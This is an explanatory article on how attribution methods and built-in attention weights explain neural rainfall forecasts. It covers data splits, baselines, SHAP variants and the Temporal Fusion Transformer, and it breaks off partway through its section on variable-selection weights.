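# Explaining neural rainfall forecasts: attribution methods, built-in weights and their stability across data splits

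## Rainfall forecasting networks and what an explanation can claim

A rainfall forecasting network is a neural network that estimates future rain from measurements of past and present weather. It is a mathematical function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, which a training algorithm changes step by step until the estimates fit a long record of past weather. Nobody writes in a rule such as "humid air and falling pressure mean rain" that could be looked up afterwards, so researchers often publish a rainfall network with an explanation. This is usually a ranking of its predictors (input variables such as humidity, wind or yesterday's rain) or a map of the places that mattered most to a forecast. Such a ranking can correctly describe what the network relies on but be wrong about what influences rainfall, or the reverse, which is a source of much of the difficulty with these explanations.

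### Forecasting tasks and network types

Forecasting tasks differ first in lead time, the gap between when a forecast is issued and the time it is for. Nowcasting covers the shortest range, which Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) put at zero to two hours in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Weather and Climate Prediction*. It relies mainly on radar, which maps rain every few minutes, and the task is usually defined as predicting the most probable next N radar frames from the last M, as in *STLDM* (2025). Physical weather models, which solve equations for the motion and heat of the air, are weak at this range because they need several hours to settle after they start. Older nowcasting systems move existing rain areas along their observed paths, so they miss storms forming and dying out.

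Radar alone is not enough to forecast rain a day ahead, so researchers use station records or reanalysis, a gridded reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. In *Benchmarking ConvLSTM for One-Day-Ahead IMDAA Rainfall-Field Prediction across Four Indian Cities*, Ghosh, Anand and colleagues (2026) used seven consecutive days of reanalysis fields (humidity, cloud cover, pressure, evaporation, wind and, in one version, past rain) to predict the following day's rain field. In *RainCheck*, Alve, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) used daily rain gauge records from 35 stations in Bangladesh to forecast both the next day's rain and the next month's total. Global models such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Nvidia's FourCastNet start from a reanalysis of the whole atmosphere and forecast it for days ahead, with rain as one variable among many. They now rival the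 physical models that weather services run.

Forecast skill drops quickly with lead time. *Deep Learning for Short-Term Precipitation Prediction in Four Major Indian Cities* (2025) lists a study of the Xiangjiang River basin in China in which the correlation between forecast and observed rain fell from 0.58 at one day to 0.21 at fifteen days.

Four network designs recur in this literature:

- A convolutional network slides a small grid of weights across a map, so that each output depends on a neighbourhood and the same weights apply everywhere. RainNet, an early example for radar, treats nowcasting as the translation of one image into another.
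- A recurrent network takes in a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward. The common form is the LSTM (long short-term memory), in which learned gates control what the memory keeps.
- The ConvLSTM, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2015 for radar nowcasting, replaces the fully connected steps inside an LSTM with convolutions. Its memory is itself a map.
- A transformer relies on attention: for every position in the input it computes weights that fix how much to draw from every other position. Distant places and times can then interact within a single layer.

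Many systems combine these parts. *Probabilistic Precipitation Nowcasting with Rectified Flow Transformers* (2026) describes MetNet as combining a ConvLSTM with attention, and its successor MetNet-2 as using a wider input area to forecast up to twelve hours ahead. More elaborate designs are not always more accurate. On the small daily grids of the four Indian cities, a plain LSTM had the lowest error for area-average rain in three, and in Delhi no trained model did better than repeating the previous day's rain.

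### Why rain is hard to forecast and to explain

Most days are dry. In the Bangladesh record, only 31% of station-days had at least 1 mm of rain, and 4% of the test days reached 44 mm, the national weather service's threshold for moderately heavy rain. A network that minimises its average squared error on such data tends to make middling forecasts. In Delhi, Ghosh and colleagues counted 43 high-rainfall days in the test years, and none of their five ConvLSTM training runs predicted any day above the threshold. Using the previous day's rain as the forecast caught 49% of them. An explanation averaged over all days mostly reflects dry and drizzly days, so it may have little bearing on floods. Some datasets have the opposite imbalance. SEVIR, a widely used American radar collection, draws on severe storms and, as *Extreme Weather Nowcasting via Local Precipitation Pattern Prediction* (2026) points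 out, represents ordinary rain poorly.

The predictors also overlap. Wind speed can be calculated from the two wind components, and humid days are often cloudy. When two predictors carry nearly the same information, a network can rely on either, or on both in any proportion, and make almost the same forecasts. Facts about rain don't determine how a ranking should divide the credit between them. Ghosh and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by scoring their three wind variables as one group.

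Neighbouring observations resemble each other too. The median correlation between two Bangladeshi stations is 0.31 for the amount of rain on the same day and 0.51 for whether it rained at all. Successive days are also correlated. In Mumbai, the spatial pattern of one day's rain had a median correlation of 0.39 with the next day's, compared with less than 0.10 in the other three cities. The 618,650 station-days that Alve and colleagues used therefore provide much less evidence than the same number of independent observations would.

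A further difficulty, specific to explanation, is that many explanation methods were developed for classification, where a network chooses between labels such as "cat" and "dog" and an explanation can refer to the boundary between them. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) observe in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* that a forecast of a continuous quantity has no such boundary. The size and direction of each influence matter, and someone has to decide what to compare the forecast with. For example, the explanation for a forecast of 30 mm depends on whether it is compared with a dry day or with the usual 25 mm for July.

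### Splits and reference forecasts

Researchers divide a weather record into training, validation and test data. They use the training data to set the network's adjustable numbers and the validation data to make choices such as when to stop training. They keep the test data out of both steps and use them to estimate the network's error on new cases. Ghosh and colleagues trained on the monsoon seasons of 1998–2014, validated on 2015–2017 and tested on 2018–2020. They also used the validation years to choose which of five training runs to explain, so the division of the record determined which network the explanation was about.

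A split can follow one of three principles, and Alve and colleagues compared them on the same record:

- In a random split, chance assigns each case. They put 80% of station-days into training and 20% into the test, whatever the date or station.
- In a split by time, the test comes from later years. They trained on 1948–1999 and tested from 2005, leaving a gap of five years so that the last training days could not resemble the first test days.
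- In a split by place, the test comes from locations absent from training. They divided the stations into five groups and held out each group in turn (and tested on later years as well, which makes theirs a split by both place and time).

Splitting the data by time imitates forecasting at an existing station, while splitting it by place imitates forecasting for a valley without a gauge. A random split imitates neither, and with rain it permits leakage, meaning that information unavailable to a real forecaster gets into training or evaluation.

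Even an honest test error means little without something to compare it with. Meteorologists use two reference forecasts that need no learning. Climatology is the long-term average for the date and place; Alve and colleagues smoothed theirs over 15 days on either side. Persistence is the last observed value carried forward, so that tomorrow equals today. A skill score puts the comparison into one number,

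skill = 1 − (error of the model) / (error of the reference),

which is zero when the model only equals the reference and negative when it does worse. The choice of reference can change the verdict. For the spatial pattern of rain in Bengaluru, the LSTM of Ghosh and colleagues had a skill of 0.269 against persistence and 0.020 against climatology.

Climatology alone classified months in Bangladesh as having high or low rainfall with 88.4% accuracy on future years, and no trained model beat that by more than 0.8 percentage points. A ranking of predictors computed for one of those models would mostly describe how the model reproduces the usual seasonal pattern. The ranking could still be correct, but readers would learn little from it about forecasting.

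### Three claims behind one score

Suppose a network forecasts tomorrow's rain and a method of explanation gives cloud cover a high score. At least three different statements might be meant:

1. *Use.* The fitted network uses cloud cover: change that input, leave the rest alone, and the forecast changes.
2. *Association.* Cloud cover today goes together with rain tomorrow in the data, whatever any network does with it.
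3. *Cause.* If something changed the cloud cover in the real atmosphere, tomorrow's rain would change.

According to the Met Office, the UK's weather service, the thin, high cloud called cirrostratus produces no rain, but it generally forms at the leading edge of frontal systems, and one variety signals that persistent rain is likely within a day as a warm front moves in. If a network with cloud cover among its inputs uses this pattern, the claims of use and association are both true. The causal claim is false because the front produces the cloud and then the rain, and it would still arrive if the cloud were removed.

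Total cloud cover is harder to interpret than cirrostratus alone because the data column combines that high veil with deep cloud in which vapour is condensing into the drops that will fall. Papineau (1978) uses a barometer to show the difference between an indicator of rain and a cause. Rain would have followed a drop in atmospheric pressure even if the barometer had not moved, but it would not have followed without condensation. Total cloud cover includes both an indicator, like the barometer, and the condensation that produces rain. The causal claim about cloud cover is therefore not simply false, but a score for the whole column cannot settle it.

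Ghosh and colleagues included cloud cover among their predictors. When they shuffled it between test days in Delhi, so that each forecast received another day's cloud cover, the LSTM's error for area-average rain rose by 0.58 mm per day. Only shuffling past rain raised the error more (0.79). This is evidence that the network used cloud cover, but they describe such results as the sensitivity of a fitted model and do not infer physical causes from them. The same network did worse in Delhi than persistence, so a high score can show that a network relies heavily on a predictor without showing that it uses the predictor well.

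A model can use a predictor that has no association with the target. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) construct a case with two identical predictors, both unrelated to the target, and a model that subtracts one from the other. The difference is always zero, so the predictors don't affect the prediction, and the expected squared error is 1. Shuffling one of them means they no longer cancel, which raises the error to 3. The shuffled predictor therefore gets an importance of 2, even though it carries no information about the target. Something similar could happen in a real network with two nearly duplicate humidity inputs.

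In another of their cases, a predictor changes the spread of the outcome but not its mean. The best possible model under squared error forecasts the mean, so it ignores this predictor, and every score based on perturbing the predictor is zero even though it affects the outcome. This could realistically happen with rain. A measure of how unstable the air is might widen the range of possible totals more than it shifts their mean, and using that information would do little to reduce a network's squared error.

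Some methods mainly reflect which predictors the model uses and others mainly reflect association, even when they share a name. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model to predict mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. One version of the SHAP value, a popular score that divides a forecast among its predictors, gave body mass index no credit. Another version gave it credit because it is correlated with predictors the model uses. Chen and colleagues defend the first version for studying the model and the second for studying the world the data describe. That seems right, provided readers are told which version produced a chart.

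Neither version supports the causal claim. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists misreadings from published applied papers, including the statement that one predictor matters more than another "for the underlying phenomenon", and argues that no standard method supports them without strong assumptions about how the data arose. For example, summer rain in Denmark and around the Mediterranean has a correlation of −0.25, so either would be a useful predictor of the other. Kretschmer, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying causal pathways of teleconnections*, trace the link to the North Atlantic Oscillation, a seesaw of air pressure over the ocean. ICTP lecture slides about their work give a change of −0.55 in Danish rain and +0.42 in Mediterranean rain for a one-unit rise in the oscillation. The product, −0.23, accounts for nearly all of the correlation, which drops to 0.001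 once the oscillation is held fixed.

That calculation required a stated assumption about which variables cause which, and no attribution score contains one. The other way to support a causal claim is to intervene. Nobody can remove a cloud bank from the sky, but *A Practical Introduction to Regression-based Causal Inference in Meteorology (I)* (2025) notes that researchers can intervene to some extent in numerical weather models by changing the starting state, running the equations again and comparing the rain. The reliability of the result depends on how well the model represents the physics.

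### Kinds of explanation and the words for them

A local explanation covers a single forecast, such as why a network predicted 60 mm for Mumbai on a particular day, while a global explanation covers the network's behaviour over a whole dataset. Researchers often produce global explanations by averaging local ones, but this can lose information. If high pressure lowers the forecast in one season and raises it in another, its signed scores may cancel out. Averaging absolute values prevents this but removes the direction of the effect.

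*A Machine Learning Explainability Tutorial for Atmospheric Sciences* (Flora, Potvin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a predictor's relevance from its importance, a distinction it says the literature often neglects. Relevance is the predictor's contribution to the model's output, and importance is its contribution to how well that output matches observations. A noisy humidity sensor could change the forecasts every day without improving any of them, so it would have high relevance but no importance. Shuffling a predictor and tracking the change in error measures importance, whereas a SHAP value for a forecast measures relevance. Published charts tend to label both "feature importance".

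Explanations also differ in where they come from. Post-hoc attribution uses a separate method, applied after training, to compute a score for each input. A built-in mechanism is a part of the network itself, such as an attention layer, whose weights researchers read as an explanation. Built-in weights are appealing because the network computes with them. But one readable layer does not make the whole network readable in the way a short linear regression is, because the layers before and after it remain opaque. In *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025) make a related distinction between statistical understanding, which means knowing how inputs map to outputs, and component-level understanding, which means being able to identify the part of a model responsible for a success or a failure. They argue that post-hoc methods give only statistical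 understanding.

Researchers use "interpretable" and "explainable" inconsistently, so the words are a poor guide to what an explanation can claim. Flora and colleagues use interpretability for models that people can understand without additional methods, and explainability for the approximate understanding of opaque models through post-hoc methods. Higgs and colleagues do the same, but Yang and colleagues treat the two words as interchangeable. Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, observes that authors frequently write "interpretability" for what he calls explainability, but not the reverse.

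Flora and colleagues tabulate definitions from ten earlier works, and these differ in substance as well as wording. In one, interpretability means extracting knowledge about relationships in the data, which is association. In another, it means the ability to identify cause and effect between a system's inputs and outputs, which is close to use but could easily be mistaken for a claim about the atmosphere. Several others concern only whether a human can follow the result. The word "interpretable" in a rainfall paper's title may therefore have any of these meanings, and readers can find out which by checking what was computed.

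## What post-hoc attribution methods calculate

A post-hoc attribution method scores each input to a trained network. In the formulas here, x stands for all the inputs to one forecast, xᵢ for a single input (such as yesterday's rain at a station or the humidity at one grid point) and f(x) for the forecast. Some methods measure how strongly the forecast responds to a change in xᵢ, and others divide the forecast into contributions from each input. The two kinds of score can differ greatly. For example, if a network responds sharply to humidity but today's humidity is exactly average, humidity has a high sensitivity score but contributes nothing to the difference between today's forecast and an average day's.

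### From a rain field to one number

Most of these formulas need f(x) to be a single number, but many rainfall networks produce a map. *Data-driven rainfall prediction at a regional scale* (Kalita, Vilallonga and Atchade, 2025) describes a convolutional network that turns 57 input fields over Ghana into a 64-by-64-pixel map of one day's rain. Listing how every output pixel responds to every pixel of every input field would take about 956 million numbers per forecast. Whoever applies the method therefore has to choose one number to summarise the map, such as the rain at one town, the average over a river basin or the total over the map.

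In the sensitivity formula that Kalita and colleagues give for their network, the summary is half the sum of the squared pixel values. The gradient of this quantity is

Σₚ (rain forecast at pixel p) × (response of pixel p to the input),

so a pixel with 40 mm counts forty times as much as one with 1 mm, and a dry pixel does not count at all. An input that mainly keeps the north of the country dry would get a low score. The formula then takes absolute values, adds them up over the grid and averages over the test days, which leaves one number per input field.

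Such summaries also miss changes in where the rain falls. Suppose a slightly stronger westerly wind carries an unchanged area of rain ten kilometres east. Some towns become dry and others wet, but the total and the sum of squares stay the same, so the gradient of either with respect to that change in the wind is zero.

The alternative is to compute scores for each output separately and combine them afterwards. This takes more computing, and the combined score can still hide which output an input affects. In a three-variable test system, Higgs and colleagues found that one input owed most of its importance to its effect on a single output, which the combined scores did not show. Ye, Qi and colleagues estimated daily rain across China in *A Dual-TransUNet Deep Learning Framework for Multi-Source Precipitation Merging* (2026). They averaged their SHAP scores over all days and grid cells, so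 each predictor has a single score covering both the monsoon coast and the western deserts.

Meteorologists faced the same problem with physical models. A study cited by Higgs and colleagues examined a badly forecast snowstorm on the US East Coast and calculated sensitivities for several quantities, including the forecast error, the rotation of the low-level winds and vertical motion. For rain, separate explanations of the amount, the position and the area above a flood threshold would be more informative than one explanation of the total.

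### Methods that use gradients

Saliency is the gradient of the forecast with respect to each input:

saliencyᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

The software runs the network forwards to get the forecast, then traces the effect of each input backwards with the same procedure used to adjust the weights in training. One backward pass gives the scores for all inputs. Each score is how much the forecast would change, per unit, if that input changed very slightly and all the others stayed the same. Many papers plot the absolute value, which hides whether increasing the input would raise or lower the forecast. Scores in millimetres of rain per degree and millimetres per hectopascal are not comparable until the inputs have a common scale.

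Saliency can miss the reason for a forecast. Suppose a model with one input forecasts no rain up to 70% humidity and 0.5 mm for every percentage point above that. At 90%, the forecast is 10 mm and the saliency is 0.5 mm per point. At 65%, the forecast is zero and so is the saliency, because a slightly different humidity would still give no rain. A saliency map for a dry forecast can therefore be blank even when low humidity is the only reason for the forecast. *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (2021) concludes more generally that gradients can estimate sensitivity, but that sensitivity is not the same as attribution. The terminology can be confusing. Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, use "salience" for methods that measure contributions and "sensitivity" for those that include saliency maps.

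Input×Gradient turns the slope into a contribution by multiplying it by the input's value:

scoreᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

Multiplying the slope by the input xᵢ gives the contribution xᵢ would make, compared with an input of zero, if today's slope applied all the way down to zero. The slope is constant in a linear model but not in the humidity model, where the method attributes 90 × 0.5 = 45 mm of rain to humidity even though the forecast is only 10 mm.

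Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the forecast and passes it back through the network one layer at a time, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that fed it. If neuron j has activation aⱼ and a connection of weight wⱼₖ to neuron k, its contribution to k is zⱼₖ = aⱼwⱼₖ, and its relevance is

Rⱼ = Σₖ [zⱼₖ / (ε + Σⱼ zⱼₖ)] × Rₖ

The small constant ε prevents division by a number close to zero. The final scores divide the forecast among the inputs according to the signals that passed through the network, using one of several possible rules. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 10, to which humidity contributes +12 and pressure −2. The rule above, with ε close to zero, gives humidity 12 and pressure −2. The α1β0 rule counts only positive contributions, so it gives humidity 10 and pressure 0. The γ rule enlarges positive weights before dividing, and with γ = 1 it gives humidity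 10.9 and pressure −0.9.

All three pairs add up to 10. But rain forecasts depend on opposing influences, and α1β0 removes the ones that reduce rain. Higgs and colleagues consider it better suited to classification, where the aim is to find evidence for a label, though they say it may help identify the inputs driving an extreme. In networks that set negative signals to zero and add no constants inside their neurons, the basic rule gives the same result as Input×Gradient.

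Integrated Gradients deals with changing slopes by averaging them along a path. The user chooses a baseline input x′, and the method computes

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the straight line from x′ to x)

In practice the software computes the gradient at some 20 to 300 evenly spaced points and takes the mean. Each input's score is the part of the difference between this forecast and the baseline forecast that came from the change in that input, if all inputs moved from their baseline values to their actual values together. In the humidity model with a baseline of 50%, the slope is zero for the first half of the way to 90% and 0.5 for the second half. The average is 0.25, so the score is 40 × 0.25 = 10 mm. This always equals the difference between the two forecasts, because adding up the slope along the path gives the total change in the forecast. The method can also explain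 the dry day, when 65% humidity gets a score of −10 mm against a baseline of 90%.

Gradients often fluctuate along the path, and averaging removes only part of the noise. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, reduce this noise in image classifiers by smoothing the weight that each input gets at each step. The resulting scores are steadier but no longer follow the formula above, so readers may need to check which version a paper's methods section means by "Integrated Gradients".

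Grad-CAM uses the feature maps inside a convolutional network, each of which records where a learned pattern occurs. For every map Aᵏ in a chosen layer, usually the last convolutional one, it averages the gradient of the forecast over the map's cells to get a weight αₖ. It then adds up the weighted maps, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the input:

Grad-CAM map = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

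A Grad-CAM map shows the broad areas where the layer contains patterns that raise the forecast. It leaves out areas that lower the forecast, such as a tongue of dry air. It may also leave out a pattern that raises the forecast in the west and lowers it in the east, because the pattern's average gradient can be close to zero. The network has mixed its predictors together by the last layer, so the map can highlight the Bay of Bengal without showing whether the humidity or the wind there was responsible. The map's values do not add up to the forecast.

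### Methods that replace inputs

Occlusion replaces part of the input and records the change:

scoreₚ = f(x) − f(x with patch p replaced)

One method slides a square patch across a radar image, replaces the values inside it, and maps how the forecast changes for each patch position. It does not need access to the network's interior. Its results depend on the size of the patch and the replacement value.

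The patch can be an entire predictor. Kalita and colleagues were concerned that a variable could have high sensitivity without being needed for an accurate forecast. They therefore switched off whole input fields by multiplying them by zero and measured the fitted network's error on the test days. A sampling algorithm tried many combinations of fields, favouring those with a low error and few fields switched on. A field's score is the share of sampled combinations in which it stayed on.

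Permutation importance is the name for the shuffling that Ghosh and colleagues applied to cloud cover. It also uses the forecast error, but takes its replacement values from other days:

importanceⱼ = (error after shuffling predictor j between days) − (original error)

Analysts usually shuffle predictor j's values across days several times. The score measures how much accuracy the fitted network loses when those values come from the wrong days. It cannot be used to explain a particular forecast.

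Occlusion replaces one input at a time, so its scores can add up to more than the forecast when inputs interact. For example, if a model multiplies moisture by uplift (rising air) and both equal 1, the forecast is 1. Setting either input to zero reduces the forecast to zero, so occlusion gives each a score of 1, and the scores add up to twice the forecast.

SHAP avoids this double counting with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. Let v(S) be the forecast when only the predictors in the set S are known. With d predictors, the Shapley value of predictor i is

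φᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where |S| is the number of predictors in S. The factorials have a simple interpretation. Imagine that the predictors become known one after another in a random order. The Shapley value is the average change in the forecast at the moment predictor i becomes known. In the moisture and uplift model, with zero standing in for an unknown value, whichever arrives first changes nothing and whichever arrives second adds 1. Averaged over the two orders, each gets ½.

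Calculating Shapley values exactly requires every subset of the predictors, and 57 predictors have about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ subsets. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* puts the practical limit at about 20 predictors. KernelSHAP samples some subsets and fits a weighted regression, so its scores can vary between runs. DeepSHAP calculates approximate values for small components of a network and passes them backwards through it. TreeSHAP is fast and exact, but works only for models built from decision trees.

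### The choice of baseline

An input's contribution is always a share of the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. In the simplest linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, the contribution is the weight times the difference between the input's value and its baseline value. Because the data don't determine the baseline, even this model has no single correct attribution.

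Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, used a small neural network trained on climate simulations to show how much the choice of baseline matters. The network took a map of one year's average temperatures and estimated the global temperature that greenhouse gases and other external influences would produce that year without natural fluctuations such as El Niño. Its average error on test simulations was about 0.07°C. It estimated 15.4°C for a simulated map of 2022, and Mamalakis et al. explained this one estimate against four baselines.

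| Baseline map | Network's output for it | Difference to explain | Where most of the credit went |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C everywhere | almost 0°C | +15.4°C | the band from 55°S to 55°N, and parts of Antarctica |
| average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| the year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | northern Pacific and Southern Ocean |
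| average of 2070–2100 | 18.0°C | −2.6°C | most of the globe, with a pattern similar to that for 1850–1880 |

The zero baseline highlights the tropics because temperatures there are furthest from freezing. The pre-industrial baseline shows which regions the network used to detect warming, so the deep tropics fade and the Himalayas become prominent. Both maps are correct, but they measure contributions relative to different baselines. The maps do not simply reproduce the differences in temperature. The high latitudes had warmed a great deal since 1850–1880 but received little attribution, possibly because their large natural swings make them a poor guide to the global trend.

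Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP gave almost identical maps when they shared a baseline. Mamalakis and colleagues attribute this to the network's simplicity and its nearly linear task, so rainfall networks may not show the same agreement. Where predictors interact, changing the baseline can reverse a result. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* works through a product of two inputs, which has the same form as the moisture and uplift model. For the same model and forecast, Integrated Gradients gives each input ½ if the baseline has neither moisture nor uplift, but gives moisture 0 and uplift 1 if the baseline is moist air without uplift.

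Input×Gradient and basic LRP implicitly use a baseline of zero, so an input of zero always gets a score of zero. If a network takes yesterday's rain in millimetres, a dry day yesterday can never get credit for a low forecast. Many researchers, however, subtract the mean from each predictor and divide by its standard deviation. Zero then means average, so a dry day has a negative value and can receive a score. This rescaling changes what the scores measure, but papers usually don't mention this effect.

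An average map is an awkward baseline for rain because it shows light rain everywhere, which no real day resembles. Higgs and colleagues suggest using the climatology for the date, a reference forecast or another member of an ensemble (a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states) as the baseline. Ye and colleagues took another common approach, comparing each case with a random sample of other cases and averaging the results. This avoids the artificial average day, but how SHAP uses the sampled days depends on how it treats correlated predictors.

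### Two Shapley values for the same forecast

The Shapley formula leaves v(S) open. When only some predictors are known, something has to stand in for the rest, and there are two main choices:

- The interventional version draws the unknown predictors from the whole record, regardless of the known ones. This breaks the correlation between them.
- The conditional version draws them from cases that match the known ones, which preserves the correlation.

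Consider a model that forecasts 2·x₁ mm of rain above average and ignores x₂. Both predictors follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), their correlation is 0.9, and both equal 1 today. The forecast is therefore 2. The four values of v are:

| Known predictors | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 2 | 2 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 1.8 |
| both | 2 | 2 |

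The two versions differ only in the third row. In the interventional version, knowing x₂ doesn't change the distribution of x₁, so x₁ still averages 0. In the conditional version, x₁ averages 0.9 on days with x₂ = 1, so the expected forecast is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8.

With two predictors there are two orders, and the Shapley value is the average of the two changes. The interventional values are

φ₁ = ½(2 − 0) + ½(2 − 0) = 2
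φ₂ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(2 − 2) = 0

and the conditional values are

φ₁ = ½(2 − 0) + ½(2 − 1.8) = 1.1
φ₂ = ½(1.8 − 0) + ½(2 − 2) = 0.9

Both pairs add up to 2. With a correlation of r instead of 0.9, the conditional values would be 2 − r and r. They equal the interventional values when the predictors are uncorrelated and get closer to an even split as r approaches 1.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether x₂ should get 0 or 0.9. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses a similar example, with a model that returns x₁, to argue that conditional values can mislead when predictors are highly correlated. If the aim is to find out what the network does, it is hard to justify giving nearly half the credit to an input that has no effect on the forecast. The usual reply is that the interventional calculation relies on unrealistic combinations of inputs. To find v when only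 x₁ is known, it holds x₁ at 1 and draws x₂ from the whole record. More than half of those draws fall outside the range that contains 95% of real values of x₂ on days when x₁ is 1. This is harmless here because the model ignores x₂, but a network that uses both inputs would have to make forecasts for weather that never occurs, and those forecasts would affect the score.

Unused inputs may also deserve credit because they can carry information about the inputs that the model does use. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) discusses this argument as part of the debate over indirect influence. Such credit doesn't break the rules of the Shapley value. As *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) notes, the rule that a player who adds nothing gets nothing applies to v, not to the model, and knowing x₂ changes the expected forecast in the conditional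 v.

Chen and colleagues recommend interventional values for studying a model and conditional values for studying the data, and they tested both uses. In one experiment, they ranked the inputs to a model of loan defaults and replaced each applicant's inputs with their average values, following that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. In the other, they simulated patients' response to a drug from 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes.

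The loan experiment changes the model's inputs and records its output, so it was likely to favour the interventional version. The gene experiment is more informative, but the conditional version's advantage there came partly from the choice of model. With a different model that spreads its weights over correlated genes, the interventional version also divided the credit among them. Conditional values also require an estimate of how all the predictors vary together, and any error in that estimate passes into the scores. Chen and colleagues assumed normal distributions, which suit few rainfall variables. The interventional version therefore seems the better choice for supporting the narrow claim that a network uses an input, as long as readers remember that it tests the network on unrealistic combinations of inputs.

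Neither version identifies a cause in the atmosphere, because the results are (2, 0) and (1.1, 0.9) whether x₁ drives x₂, x₂ drives x₁ or a passing front drives both. The word "interventional" can be misleading here, since the intervention only replaces a number in the model's input.

Charts labelled "SHAP" can show different versions of the method. KernelSHAP normally breaks the correlations between inputs, while TreeSHAP can either break or keep them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites work that distinguishes four definitions of a Shapley value for model explanation, which give different results even in simple examples.

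### Unrealistic inputs and grouped predictors

Permutation importance, like interventional SHAP, evaluates the model on combinations of inputs that are rare or absent in real data. In the two-predictor example, x₁ and x₂ differ by more than one standard deviation on about 2.5% of real days, but shuffling one of them raises this to 48%. With weather data, shuffling can produce a monsoon day with full cloud cover, heavy rain the day before and the humidity of a dry winter day.

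Shuffling humidity values between days can create impossible combinations of weather conditions. The network still produces forecasts for these combinations, but it was trained only on real weather, so nothing has corrected its behaviour on them. A large rise in error after shuffling may mean that the network relies on humidity for good forecasts, or that it behaves erratically when humidity is inconsistent with the other inputs, and the score does not separate these two effects.

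Occlusion can be worse, because the replacement may not be a real value. Blanking out a square in the middle of a storm on a radar image creates a dry hole with straight edges, and the network may respond to those edges. Replacing a whole field avoids the edges but can still make the inputs contradict one another. Kalita and colleagues used relative humidity, specific humidity and temperature, each at seven levels of the atmosphere. Relative humidity depends on the other two and on pressure, so setting it to zero at one level contradicts the value that the remaining fields imply. Integrated Gradients also passes through artificial states, since a point halfway between a dry day and a cyclone may not be possible weather.

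Higgs and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet measured how much this distorts explanations of realistic weather and climate models. One remedy is to fill the gap with values that fit the rest of the input, drawn from a statistical or generative model. This requires a second model, which may be wrong, and it changes what the attribution measures. If the remaining fields almost determine the humidity, a realistic replacement will be close to the original and the forecast will hardly change, even if the network relies heavily on humidity.

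A simpler option is to group related predictors and shuffle or replace them together, as Ghosh and colleagues did with their wind variables, so that their values stay consistent with one another. Grouping also removes the need to divide credit between near-duplicates. In the example above, the group of x₁ and x₂ gets a score of 2 from both kinds of Shapley value. Eight groups have only 256 subsets, so an analyst can calculate their Shapley values exactly. Higgs and colleagues propose groups that follow the physics, such as fields that vary together or a connected weather feature.

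Perturbing predictors in groups still leaves contradictions between the groups. If all the moisture variables come from another day, they are consistent with one another but may not fit the pressure, the cloud or yesterday's rain. If a third predictor were correlated with both x₁ and x₂, the two kinds of Shapley value would differ again, this time over the group's share. A group score also cannot show which member the network uses, and different groupings can produce different rankings. Predictors also have to be grouped before they are perturbed. Adding up pixel scores over a region afterwards makes a map easier to read, but the scores still come from the same artificial inputs.

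Some researchers instead remove correlated predictors before training. Higgs and colleagues describe a study of the low-pressure systems that bring monsoon rain to South Asia, in which researchers dropped predictors until no pair had a correlation of 0.5 or more. This makes the scores easier to compute and compare, but the remaining predictors also act as proxies for the removed ones. If x₁ were removed from the two-predictor example, the best forecast from x₂ alone would be 1.8·x₂ mm. An interventional explanation of the new model would correctly credit x₂ with 1.8 mm today, but the score would not show that x₂ was acting as a proxy for x₁.

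## What attention and variable-selection weights measure

The network produces built-in weights, such as those for each predictor or each past day, with every forecast, without extra computation. It computes them from real weather data, so they avoid the artificial inputs that shuffling and occlusion create. But a weight describes only one multiplication inside the network, and its meaning depends on what it multiplies and what later layers do with the result.

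### Inside the Temporal Fusion Transformer

Lim, Arık and colleagues (2019), in *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting*, introduced a network of this kind that hydrologists have since adopted. It forecasts several future steps at once from three groups of inputs: fixed attributes (such as the elevation of a river basin), past observations, and inputs known in advance (such as the date). For each past day, it combines the observations in four steps:

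1. A linear layer turns each predictor's value into a vector, a list of numbers with the same length for every predictor.
2. Each vector passes through its own small network. This network computes an adjustment, multiplies it by learned gates between 0 and 1, adds it to the vector and normalises the total.
3. Another gated network takes the vectors of all the predictors together, along with a summary of the fixed attributes, and computes a score sⱼ for each predictor j. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one: vⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ).
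4. The layer multiplies each processed vector from step 2 by its weight and adds up the results: Σⱼ vⱼ × (processed vector of j).

The vⱼ are the variable-selection weights. With two predictors, scores of 1.39 and 0 give weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The later layers receive the day's observations only as the combined vector.

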